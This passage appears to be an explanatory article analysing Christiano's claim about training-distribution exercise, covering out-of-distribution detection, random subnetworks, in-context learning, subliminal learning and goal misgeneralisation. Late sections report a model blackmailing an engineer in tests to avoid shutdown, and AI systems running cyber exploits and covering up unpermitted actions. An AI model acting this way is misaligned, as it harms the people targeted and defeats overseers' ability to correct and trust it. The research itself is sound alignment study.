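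If a system could recognise unfamiliar inputs, it could stop before doing harm. A participant in the online discussion of Christiano's claim proposed doing this with an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an input x into a short code E(x) and then rebuilds the input from the code as D(E(x)). The system would shut down whenever the rebuilding error

‖x − D(E(x))‖

rose above some threshold. Suppose a factory robot opens an emergency exit by mistake. Daylight and distant buildings look nothing like its training data, so they would compress badly and the robot would stop.

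A reply in the same discussion pointed out that such a detector can miss important cases. Suppose the factory installs a new machine with its own AI, and the robot has never worked alongside another AI. The machine may look and move enough like the old ones to compress well, so the robot carries on. Covering every possible code in the training data isn't enough either, because a new input may compress to the wrong code, and the robot would then mistake the new situation for a familiar one.

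Other detectors use a classifier's internal features or its confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether an input comes from the training distribution. Training a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, and a detector based on such a classifier's features was barely better than chance at flagging dogs. A classifier's confidence is low for a photograph from the training distribution that shows two objects, but can be high for a striped texture unlike anything in its training data. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of images from the training distribution also accepted, on average, more than 60% of images from outside it.

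Estimating the probability of the input itself does not solve the problem either, because unfamiliarity is a comparison. By Bayes' rule, how likely an input is to come from some other distribution depends on the ratio

p(x | other distribution) / p(x)

and p(x) supplies only the denominator. A rare input may still come from the training distribution, as any pair of 16-digit numbers does in the example above. Larger models and broader training data improve detection, but the same paper found substantial errors even in a very large image model. It also found a cost to one popular remedy. Training a classifier to be unsure about a set of unusual images made it more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar ones, which it should have been able to handle.

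Most of this research concerns image classification. Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied detection much less for agents, where the safety problems are greatest. No detector that examines only the input can catch a pure concept shift. For example, a model trained on ordinary sums has seen 12+19 many times, and the string is the same when the writer means the digits to be read backwards.

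## The argument premise by premise

Christiano gave the argument in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligent behaviour is too improbable to arise without optimisation.
2. In a model trained by gradient descent, the only optimisation is for performance on the training distribution.
3. That optimisation shapes a part of the model only if the part is exercised on the training distribution.
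4. Therefore, if a part of the model behaves intelligently, it was exercised on the training distribution.

Optimisation here means any process that searches many possibilities for ones that score well. The conclusion follows only if the optimisation that made a part of the model intelligent acted on that same part. The most serious objection to the third premise relies on the possibility that training one thing can make another thing in the model intelligent.

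### Intelligence by chance

Chance rarely produces a skill. Shintani used the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. A program that answered each sum with three random digits would get them all right with a probability of one in 10 to the power 30,000. A network with random weights is a little different, because its structure favours some patterns of answers over others. But Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, call the chance of guessing a billion weights that behave like ChatGPT "astronomically small".

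An experiment by Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, seems to contradict the first premise. They set the 69 million weights of an image classifier at random, never changed them, and switched off 70% of the connections. The remaining network classified 73.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the same as a standard network of similar size trained in the ordinary way.

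Their explanation is that a large network contains an enormous number of subnetworks. Let q be the tiny probability that a particular subnetwork happens to be good, and N the number of subnetworks. If the subnetworks were independent, the probability that none of them is good would be

(1 − q)ᴺ

As the network gets wider, N grows so fast that this probability approaches zero. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarises a later proof that a random network contains a subnetwork closely approximating any given target network, if the random network is twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats the existence of such subnetworks as settled and finding them efficiently as the open problem.

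The search is also the reply to the objection. Any ten-digit telephone number will turn up somewhere in a long enough string of random digits, but saying where it starts takes about ten digits. Similarly, there are about 2 to the power 61 million ways to keep 30% of 69 million weights, so describing one choice takes about 61 million bits of information. Ramanujan and colleagues got that information from labelled photographs. They gave each connection a score s, used only the connections with the highest scores, and updated every score by the rule

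s ← s − α·(∂L/∂I)·Z·w

Here Z·w is the signal the connection would carry to the next neuron, ∂L/∂I is how the loss changes with that neuron's input, and α is a step size. This is gradient descent on the scores instead of the weights. With nearly all the connections switched on, the network's outputs were random.

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, describe a harder case for the first premise. They froze the inner layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back. With an internal state of 1,024 numbers per token, these models scored 100% on four tasks, including adding ten-digit numbers and recognising balanced parentheses. Training had adjusted the tables to encode the inputs so that the random layers computed the right answer.

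The researchers again used task data, this time to find the encoding. The frozen layers also affected the loss on every training example, so they were exercised, and Christiano's conclusion holds for them. But training never changed them, so premise 3 does not explain why they were useful. They were useful because of the transformer design, the large number of random computations available, and an encoding that selected among those computations.

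The same experiments also show the limits of what a random network happens to contain. When the internal state was only 16 numbers, accuracy on one of the four tasks, adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, fell from 100% to 1.3%. Zhong and Andreas also trained models to memorise a table that assigned an arbitrary number to each pair of numbers. A fully trained model learned 80.5% of the entries, and one with frozen inner layers learned 4.5%. The frozen model had fewer trainable weights, but that doesn't explain the whole gap, because it also stored less in each of them, 0.41 bits against 2.88. A random network may already contain something close to a simple, regular procedure, but there is no reason to expect it to contain arbitrary facts.

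Gan and Isola found a setting in which guessing does work. They made thousands of small random changes to the weights of pretrained language models, scored each altered model on examples of a task, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. For models with up to eight billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods that used the same training computation. Some of the gain came from better-formatted answers, and the vote gave the method an advantage over baselines that answered only once.

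Picking the best of 5,000 guesses supplies only about 12 bits of information, far too little to build a skill in mathematics or chemistry, so pre-training had evidently built most of the skill already. Larger pretrained models had more useful variants with similar weights, and in a small experiment with curves, random changes to an untrained network had almost no effect on the shape of its predictions. The first premise therefore holds for elaborate skills and arbitrary knowledge, but it is weaker for simple procedures that suit the architecture.

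### Other sources of optimisation

The second premise is false if it means that only gradient descent shapes a system. Developers also choose the architecture, and that choice can give a system considerable skill. In an earlier project described by Ramanujan and colleagues, Gaier and Ha gave every connection in a network the same weight, so that only the wiring could affect performance, and found wiring that recognised about 92% of handwritten digits. In Zhong and Andreas's experiments, the transformers with frozen inner layers added ten-digit numbers perfectly, while a fully trained LSTM, an older design, reached 53% accuracy.

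Developers also train several models and keep the best. If a team trains 1,000 models and releases the one that does best on a test outside the training distribution, it has optimised for something other than training performance. By the measure used above, that choice supplies at most ten bits, which is too little to build a complicated skill but enough to select which of two skills that training happened to build will reach users.

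Neither choosing an architecture nor selecting among trained models weakens Christiano's conclusion much. A good architecture makes some computations easier to learn or to select, but the resulting parts still run on the training inputs. A selected model got its parts from its own training. The premise needs only a small correction to say that nearly all the optimisation that goes into the weights is for training performance, and that developers' choices influence what it produces.

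The claim does not cover hand-built tools, because they are not part of the gradient-trained model. Suppose a company attaches a chess engine to a chatbot after training. The combined system can play excellent chess, although the engine had no effect on the chatbot's training loss. The claim does cover the chatbot's ability to recognise a chess question and pass it to the engine. Excluding tools is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know what the whole system can do, because the tools' skills cannot be inferred from the model's training data.

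### Learning from the prompt

Models can also acquire skills after training through in-context learning, which doesn't change their weights. A language model given a few examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt can often complete the next one. If a model can learn something this way that was absent from training, the second premise needs more than a small correction.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, worked out in detail how a simple form of in-context learning works. Suppose a story mentions a character called Marlo Tibbet, each name being one token, and the word Marlo later occurs again. An attention head in an early layer has already copied information about each token to the next position, so the position of Tibbet records that Marlo came before it. When the model reaches the second Marlo, a head in a later layer attends to the position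 of Tibbet, because it follows the first Marlo, and raises Tibbet's score as the next token. Olsson and colleagues call this later head an induction head.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including two that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated strings of random tokens, which ordinary text almost never contains. The model can therefore use a method it learned in training to learn something entirely new from the prompt. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a head that predicts the repeats lowers the loss. The heads form early in training, at a visible bump in the loss curve, as models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement also occurred at that time. Switching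 off the heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small models, but for large models the evidence that they account for most of it is only correlational.

Literal copying is a modest skill, and prompts that list examples of a task are rare in ordinary text. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for less obvious training text that could teach a model to learn from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). They searched for pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013", by training a model for one step on the earlier phrase and checking whether it then predicted the later one better. They then replaced the last token of each later phrase with a random one and continued training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the altered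 text. Its accuracy at in-context learning fell by 51% relative to a model trained on clean text, compared with 2% when the same number of tokens were replaced at random positions.

This is good evidence that ordinary text exercises the learning procedure, but the test did more than withhold practice. Chen and colleagues put random tokens where a pattern called for a particular one, which penalised the models for relying on patterns.

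The practice can come from data other than human language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter in DNA sequences. They invented 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, encoded examples as DNA letters, and asked the model to apply each rule to a new string. With one example, Evo2 did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer, but it improved steadily with more examples. It was best at copying and local changes. DNA contains many repeated sequences, so learning to predict it may well have exercised something like induction heads, but the experiment did not show which parts of the model were responsible.

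How far a learned learning procedure reaches can be calculated in a simple case. In Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*,*a simplified transformer* sees a prompt of n examples in which each output yᵢ equals w·xᵢ. The hidden weights w differ between prompts, and the model has to infer them. It first computes

c = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and then predicts xᵀMc for a new input x, where M is a matrix that it learned in training. If the inputs are independent and on a common scale, c comes close to w in a long prompt. M then only has to pass on the directions in which w varied during training.

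Suppose the inputs describe houses and the outputs are prices. In half the training prompts the price depends on floor area and age, and in the other half on floor area and number of rooms. The model will also handle prompts in which the price depends on age and number of rooms, although such tasks had zero probability in training. It will fail if the price depends on distance from the sea, because training never required M to preserve that direction. More generally, Kwon and colleagues prove that their simplified model succeeds on any task that is a weighted sum of directions from the training tasks, and that its error grows as the task points further outside the space of such sums. They report similar behaviour in ordinary transformers.

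Practice on many tasks does not guarantee a general procedure either. In the theoretical model of *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026), the general procedure comes first only if the variety of training tasks exceeds a threshold, and with longer training, solutions specialised for those tasks replace it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer did learn a general procedure. When its loss suddenly dropped, it became able to handle examples and label pairs it had never seen.

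Search while the model runs raises the same difficulty. A model may write out several plans, reject those that fail and develop the best one. This is optimisation, and its target may differ from the training score. The reply is that Christiano's argument also applies to the search procedure. On that argument, the procedure is an elaborate skill, so training must have produced it, and the model must have exercised it during training.

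This reply saves the claim for whatever is stored in the weights, but it leaves out important skills that a system acquires after training. If a model reads the manual of a new programming language in its prompt and then writes good programs in it, its knowledge of the language exists only in temporary internal activity that never influenced any training loss. If an agent writes a route-planning program and keeps using it, the program is not in the weights either. These skills would be counterexamples if they counted as parts of the model. The claim therefore has to concern parts that the trained weights determine, and a complete account of what a system can do has to include whatever those parts can learn or build.

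### Skills that appear as by-products

The third premise is certain for a part with its own weights. It is harder to defend for shared weights, because training them for one use can create skill at another. For example, practice at simple addition helps a model answer questions about months.

The most striking cases come from research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up abilities or traits from a teacher model through apparently unrelated outputs. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse a standard experiment. Teacher and student begin with identical weights. Both have a shared body g that feeds two separate sets of outputs:

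z(x) = W_z g(x)

h(x) = W_h g(x)

The outputs z are scores for the ten handwritten digits. The outputs h, called ghost outputs, have no meaning. The researchers train the teacher to classify digits using z. They then train the student to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise alone. The student's training includes no digits, labels or digit scores from the teacher, yet the student classifies digits substantially better than chance.

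The student's digit weights W_z had a gradient of zero throughout, so they are still at their random starting values. All the improvement came through g. Li and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the teacher takes one training step on a digit and the student takes one on a noise input. The student's digit scores then change by approximately

Δz ≈ −η·η_T·MMᵀ∇ℓ

where η and η_T are the two step sizes and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit scores. The matrix M measures how strongly a change made to fit the ghost outputs on noise also alters the digit scores. To see whether the change helps, multiply it by −∇ℓ, the direction that lowers the loss on the digit. The result is

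η·η_T·‖Mᵀ∇ℓ‖²

which cannot be negative. To a first approximation, then, copying meaningless outputs moves the student towards reading the digit correctly, or leaves it where it was. The derivation needs teacher and student to start from the same weights, and in the experiments transfer failed when they did not.

Training exercised the student's shared body, because the body affected the ghost outputs and so the loss. But recognising the loops in an 8 never helped the student with random noise. Christiano's claim is therefore true if it refers to the shared body, but false if it refers to the complete computation that reads digits, including W_z.

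The second premise is also weaker, because nothing in the student's own training rewarded reading digits. The teacher was optimised for that skill, and its ghost outputs carried traces of that optimisation. Developers often train models on the outputs of other models, so to find out where a student's skills came from, they may have to look at the teacher's training data as well as the student's.

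Training can produce by-products that are not skills. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained student models on numbers written by teacher models that had been given a trait, such as a love of owls. In 53 of 56 cases, the student came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was similar when the teacher had been given a hatred of the same thing. The student changed in a way its training data would not suggest, but it did not become more competent at anything.

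Training in one field can also prepare a model for another without any teacher. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models first on changing grids of coloured cells, similar to the Game of Life, and then on ordinary text. A small random network set the rule for each grid sequence, so the model had to infer a new rule every time. For a model with three billion parameters, the grid training lowered perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, by about 6%. It worked better than early training on ten times as much text. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. On school mathematics, the share of problems for which at least one of 32 answers was correct rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

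Most of the benefit came through the attention layers. This would fit with the grids having exercised a general ability to find and apply a pattern, which text also requires. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also found that abstract data from simple algorithms can give models abilities that ordinary text does not. These results support the third premise as it applies to general procedures.

Sometimes a model has a skill that it does not use until a small change brings it out. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) froze 18 language models and trained only one vector per layer, adding the same vectors to the model's internal state for every input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trained roughly a hundred times as many parameters, reached 74.5%. Since the added vectors were the same for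 every question, the frozen model must have been what distinguished one question from another.

Gröger and colleagues also taught models arbitrary rules, such as a cipher for first letters. They concluded that the models learned the table from this training but could already use one. This resembles Zhong and Andreas's finding that arbitrary information has to come from data, while a procedure may already be available.

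The experiment doesn't establish that a skill dormant until fine-tuning went unexercised during pre-training. Pre-training text contains plenty of questions, arguments and lists of choices, so it probably exercised much of the machinery behind the skill. The added vectors may only make the model use that machinery more reliably. To find out, researchers would have to identify the computation behind the improved answers and check whether it lowered the loss during pre-training.

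### The version that survives

After these corrections, the safest version of the claim is that if gradient descent gave a model's weights a skill too elaborate to arise by chance, then at least some of those weights took part in computations that affected the training loss or reward. This is nearly a tautology, given how gradient descent changes weights. It is also weak, since nearly every part of a large network meets this condition.

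Christiano's argument that transparency would be easier needs a stronger premise, that the model used the skill itself during training. The digit-reading student is an exception, because its shared body was active during training but was not reading digits.

The stronger version is best treated as a rule of thumb rather than an empirical law, because researchers have not measured how often large models acquire elaborate skills as by-products. It is usually right because the gradient consistently strengthens a skill that helps in training, while a by-product improves only when changes made for another purpose happen to help it. The by-products described above needed special conditions, such as a teacher with the same starting weights or a later task that closely resembled what the model had practised.

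The rule is most reliable for skills that need many coordinated steps and much specific knowledge, and least reliable for simple procedures that the model's architecture makes easy. It applies to the mechanisms a model uses to operate tools and learn from its prompt, but not to the tools themselves or the skills learned from the prompt.

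## Does it follow that models are unintelligent outside their training distribution?

Christiano's claim does not imply that a model behaves unintelligently on unfamiliar inputs, although one careful reader at first took it that way.

### The exchange between Shah and Christiano

Commenting on Christiano's post on the Alignment Forum, Rohin Shah agreed that good worst-case performance would be valuable but doubted that any of the three families of technique could guarantee it. Shah thought transparency tools might add some safety, but developers could not be sure the tools would reveal every possible failure in a form people understand.

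Shah then objected to the idea that researchers could concentrate on what a model does with its training data, which Shah read as assuming that the system would not generalise well beyond those data. Shah had some sympathy for this assumption, since there are strong reasons to expect generalisation to be nearly impossible, but was not confident in it, "especially when we're talking about general intelligence". If a model can act cleverly in situations absent from its training data, studying its behaviour in training might miss the actions that matter most.

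Christiano replied that the argument did not need this assumption, and restated the claim in terms of parts. Shah reread the post, found the passage clearer, and identified the words that had probably caused the misunderstanding. Christiano had written that a model's behaviour can be intelligent only "when it is exercised on the training distribution", which Shah had taken to mean that the behaviour cannot be intelligent off that distribution.

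The trouble comes from the word "when", which can mean either "while" or "if". "Pilots are only safe when they practise in simulators" could mean that pilots become dangerous as soon as they leave the simulator. Readers don't take it that way because they know that pilots practise in simulators to prepare for flying real aircraft. Most readers don't have similar background knowledge about neural networks.

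Another reader had the same difficulty and wrote out both interpretations. The mistaken one is that an agent behaves intelligently exactly when its inputs come from the training distribution, and the intended one is that a behaviour is intelligent exactly when training exercised it. The second is still too strong, because Christiano said only that exercise is necessary for intelligence, not that it is enough.

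### The missing premise

Christiano claims that training exercised every part of a model that behaves intelligently. The stronger reading, that models behave unintelligently on inputs outside the training distribution, follows only if we add the premise that a part works only on inputs like those that exercised it in training. Suppose a model behaves intelligently on an input unlike anything in its training data. By Christiano's claim, training exercised whichever part is responsible. The extra premise rules this case out, because the part could not work on such an input, but Christiano's claim alone allows it.

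The extra premise is true of some parts and false of others. Suppose one program stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, while another adds digit by digit and carries. Those sums exercise both programs equally, and both get a perfect score. But only the program that carries can also add three-digit numbers. So we can infer little about how far a part generalises from the fact that training exercised it.

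Trained networks contain parts of the more general kind, such as induction heads, which work even on random strings. So the stronger reading is false as a general statement about trained models. But Christiano's claim doesn't support the opposite view, since it is also consistent with a model that fails on every unfamiliar input.

A model's behaviour on a new input usually depends on many parts, and some may keep working while others fail. The worst case for safety is a model that keeps its skills but no longer uses them for the purpose its developers intended.

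### The Aligned or Benign Conjecture

The 2023 online discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* opened with the "Aligned or Benign Conjecture", which would rule out this worst case. Its author presented the conjecture as a rephrasing of Christiano's passage on transparency. It concerns an agent trained with an aligned loss function, meaning one that correctly scores what the developers want. The conjecture is that if a situation is too far out of distribution for the agent to stay aligned, the agent won't act intelligently either.

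The conjecture is weaker than the claim that models are unintelligent outside their training distribution. It allows a model to behave intelligently in unfamiliar situations, as long as its behaviour is also aligned. If the conjecture were true, developers would have to worry only about benign failures in those situations.

The author found the conjecture plausible but not certain, thought its truth probably depended on context, and asked for evidence against it. One example was whether an unfamiliar environment could make an agent that fights in one army defect to another and keep its fighting skills.

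Suppose an agent is trained in battles where the enemy always wears grey. The rules "fight for the army that commands you" and "fight whoever wears grey" then lead to the same actions, so they get the same loss. Whichever rule it learns, the agent practises aiming and finding cover in every battle. If its own army later changes to grey uniforms, an agent that learned to fight whoever wears grey will attack its own side as skilfully as it used to attack the enemy.

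Christiano rejected the conjecture ("I definitely don't believe this!"), arguing that a model's cognitive machinery in some sense does the same job after training as during it, but may not serve the same goal in a new situation. Nor does the goal need to have anything to do with the loss function, and still less must the model be aligned merely because the loss function ranks behaviour correctly. Another participant cited experiments on goal misgeneralisation as evidence, and the conjecture's proposer accepted the point.

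### The agent that ran past the coin

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model stays competent in new situations but pursues an aim other than the one its training was meant to instil. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal definition. Let R be the reward the developers intended and R′ some other reward. Write π for the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and π(R) for a policy that earns as much of R as possible. Goal misgeneralisation then means that

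in training: π ≈ π(R′) ≈ π(R)

in the new situation: π ≈ π(R′), but π(R′) ≉ π(R)

In training, the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with pursuing R and pursuing R′. In the new situation, the two goals require different actions, and the agent acts as if it is pursuing R′. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar general lemma that if a training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal outside that environment. The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how often it will.

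*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiments to demonstrate the effect in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. The researchers trained an agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, then tested it on new levels with the coin in random places. The agent still competently reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin and touched it only by accident.

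Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. They counted levels in which the agent died or got stuck separately from levels in which it reached the end without the coin. The share of levels in which it reached the end without the coin fell as random coins became more common in training. The original training levels were varied enough to teach the agent to handle new levels, but the coin was always at the end, so training did not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end.

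The agent seems to have had the wrong goal, rather than just being bad at finding coins. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent touched the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that moved right, with random jumps, touched it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava on the way. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

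The number of coins is a poor measure of skill in this test, since a blind program scores nearly as well. The evidence that the agent stayed competent is that it reached the end of new levels.

Armstrong and colleagues then applied a proprietary method from their company, Aligned AI. The method used images from 50 of the new levels to construct two rewards, one for reaching the right and one for the coin. A person chose between them, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. It then touched the coin in 71.70% of levels. The extra training was only 1/2,000 as long as the original, which suggests that the agent already had most of the skill needed to fetch the coin.

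Other games produced similar results. In one, the agent had to collect keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Koch and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

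### Was it a goal or a habit?

A participant in the online discussion called the environments toys and noted that the network might have found the wrong algorithm. An agent that always moves right may have nothing worth calling a goal. Koch and colleagues anticipated this objection and defined an agent's objective by its behaviour. By their definition, a system has an objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict what it does, even if the network doesn't represent the objective internally.

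An experiment in a later version of the paper makes the habit explanation more plausible for CoinRun. The agent had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow from each situation. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then built levels in which the character could walk through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it all 114 times. The actor had learned only to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

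The same version uses probabilities to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other behaviour. For a path τ through a grid, the researchers calculated p_agt(τ), the probability of the path if something goal-directed produced it, and p_dev(τ), its probability if a simple device did. A device in this sense reacts to the square in front of it without aiming at any destination. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from a goal-directed agent is

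p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location scored 0.9999, the same as paths to the correct goal. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route scored 0.0674. The researchers constructed these paths themselves, so the result shows that the measure can distinguish competent pursuit of a wrong goal from incompetence, but not that trained agents have goals.

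If the conjecture is meant as a universal law, CoinRun refutes it, because the agent kept its skill at getting through levels but did not do what its correctly specified reward was meant to teach. CoinRun is weaker evidence that a model might plan towards a harmful goal, because "go right" needs very little planning. It is consistent with Christiano's claim, since running, jumping and the tendency to go right all affected the agent's reward in training.

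### Two failures in the same agent

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2022), describes a richer example. An agent moved through a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It gained reward for a correct visit and lost reward for a wrong one. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

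After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and repeatedly lost reward. It could observe these losses, so it had enough information to stop following and look for the right order. The developers had rewarded it only for correct visits. They had not designed the agent to fail in this way, as it came from earlier work on learning by imitation.

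When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This failure was benign because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert led to a large negative reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show the same difference in the game CoinRun. Moving the coin leaves the agent competent but with the wrong aim, while changing the contrast of the image makes it fail at the game itself. Whether unfamiliar inputs make an agent incompetent therefore depends on what is unfamiliar about them. A strange partner did not interfere with the ability of Shah and colleagues' agent to steer around obstacles, but an upside-down view did.

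### Which abstractions fail first?

The last commenter in the online discussion gives a general reason to doubt the conjecture. They argue that any model implicitly relies on abstractions, which are simplified descriptions that hold well enough in the training data. Outside that data, some abstractions may fail at once while others last longer, and the ones alignment relies on may fail before the ones capabilities rely on.

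In the example of the soldier, finding cover relies on walls stopping bullets, which remains true in almost any battle, but loyalty relies on the enemy wearing grey, which could change overnight. In CoinRun, the agent's ability to get through a level relied on how platforms and monsters behave, while its success at getting coins relied on where the designers put them.

The comment presents this as an objection to Christiano's claim, but it is evidence only against the conjecture, which Christiano also rejects, because the model could have used all the abstractions in question during training. The comment also does not establish that alignment usually fails first. The upside-down view broke the agent's basic skills, so the agent could not use them for the wrong purpose. To predict which kind of failure will occur, a researcher has to know which abstractions each part of the model relies on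 and which of them a new situation breaks. Whether capabilities tend to generalise further than alignment in highly capable models is a separate question.

### Making alignment training reach further

Recent work on language models has tried to make alignment carry over to new situations too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's Claude 4 model. In fictional ethical dilemmas, the model sometimes did things such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Such blackmail takes some competence, since the model has to find compromising information in emails, work out whom it would hurt and write an effective threat.

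Kutasov and colleagues attribute the failure largely to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In the tests, the model acted on its own with software tools, so the tests were out-of-distribution for the safety training, though not necessarily for training as a whole. The researchers suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and used what it had learned from text earlier in training about how AIs behave in such stories. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. If they are right, the harmful behaviour drew on abilities that an earlier stage of training had exercised, as Christiano's claim would predict.

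The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced dilemmas similar to the tests and declined to misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text of this kind, it fell to about 1%.

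The researchers then tried training examples much less like the tests, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and asked the AI for advice, so the AI had no decision to make and no tools to use. About 3 million tokens of these examples reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

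The two kinds of training differed more on separate automated audits, which covered a broader range of behaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas didn't improve the audit results, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same weakness. Its training had included test-like dilemmas and its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

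The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, none written with the blackmail test in mind. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that training a model on advice to other people changes its own behaviour because the advice teaches ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. If the model uses the same reasoning to advise and to act, then training on advice exercises a part that the model also uses in the tests. This would be an example of alignment generalising to a new situation through shared parts, but the researchers measured behaviour and did not identify the part.

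Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models adopted different values. As with the coin and the end of the level, the fine-tuning examples were compatible with more than one aim, but here the developers could use the earlier documents to influence which one the model learned.

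Some remedies for model misbehaviour generalise widely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that their own tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

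Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, as of December 2026, Anthropic's alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These actions require skill, so the models must have remained intelligent even where their alignment failed.

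## Theoretical reasons to expect generalisation to fail, and the replies

In questioning Christiano's argument, Rohin Shah mentioned strong reasons to expect generalisation to be nearly impossible. The best known is that training data alone never determine the right answer for an input they do not contain. Some theorists have formalised this observation in theorems, and others have proved that models will generalise under certain extra assumptions. Most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions fit real models and tasks.

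### No free lunch

Suppose a model has to learn a yes-or-no rule about strings of three bits, and its training data cover four of the eight strings. The answer for 000 is no, and the answer for 001, 010 and 100 is yes. The rules "at least one bit is 1" and "exactly one bit is 1" both fit these examples, but they disagree on all four missing strings (011, 101, 110 and 111). Both rules have zero training loss, so more training on the same four strings gives no reason to prefer either.

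There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label the four missing strings, and all of them fit the training data. Whatever a learner answers for 011, eight of the labellings agree with it and eight do not. The same is true for each of the other three strings, so any fixed set of answers gets an average of two out of four right, or 50%, over the 16 labellings.

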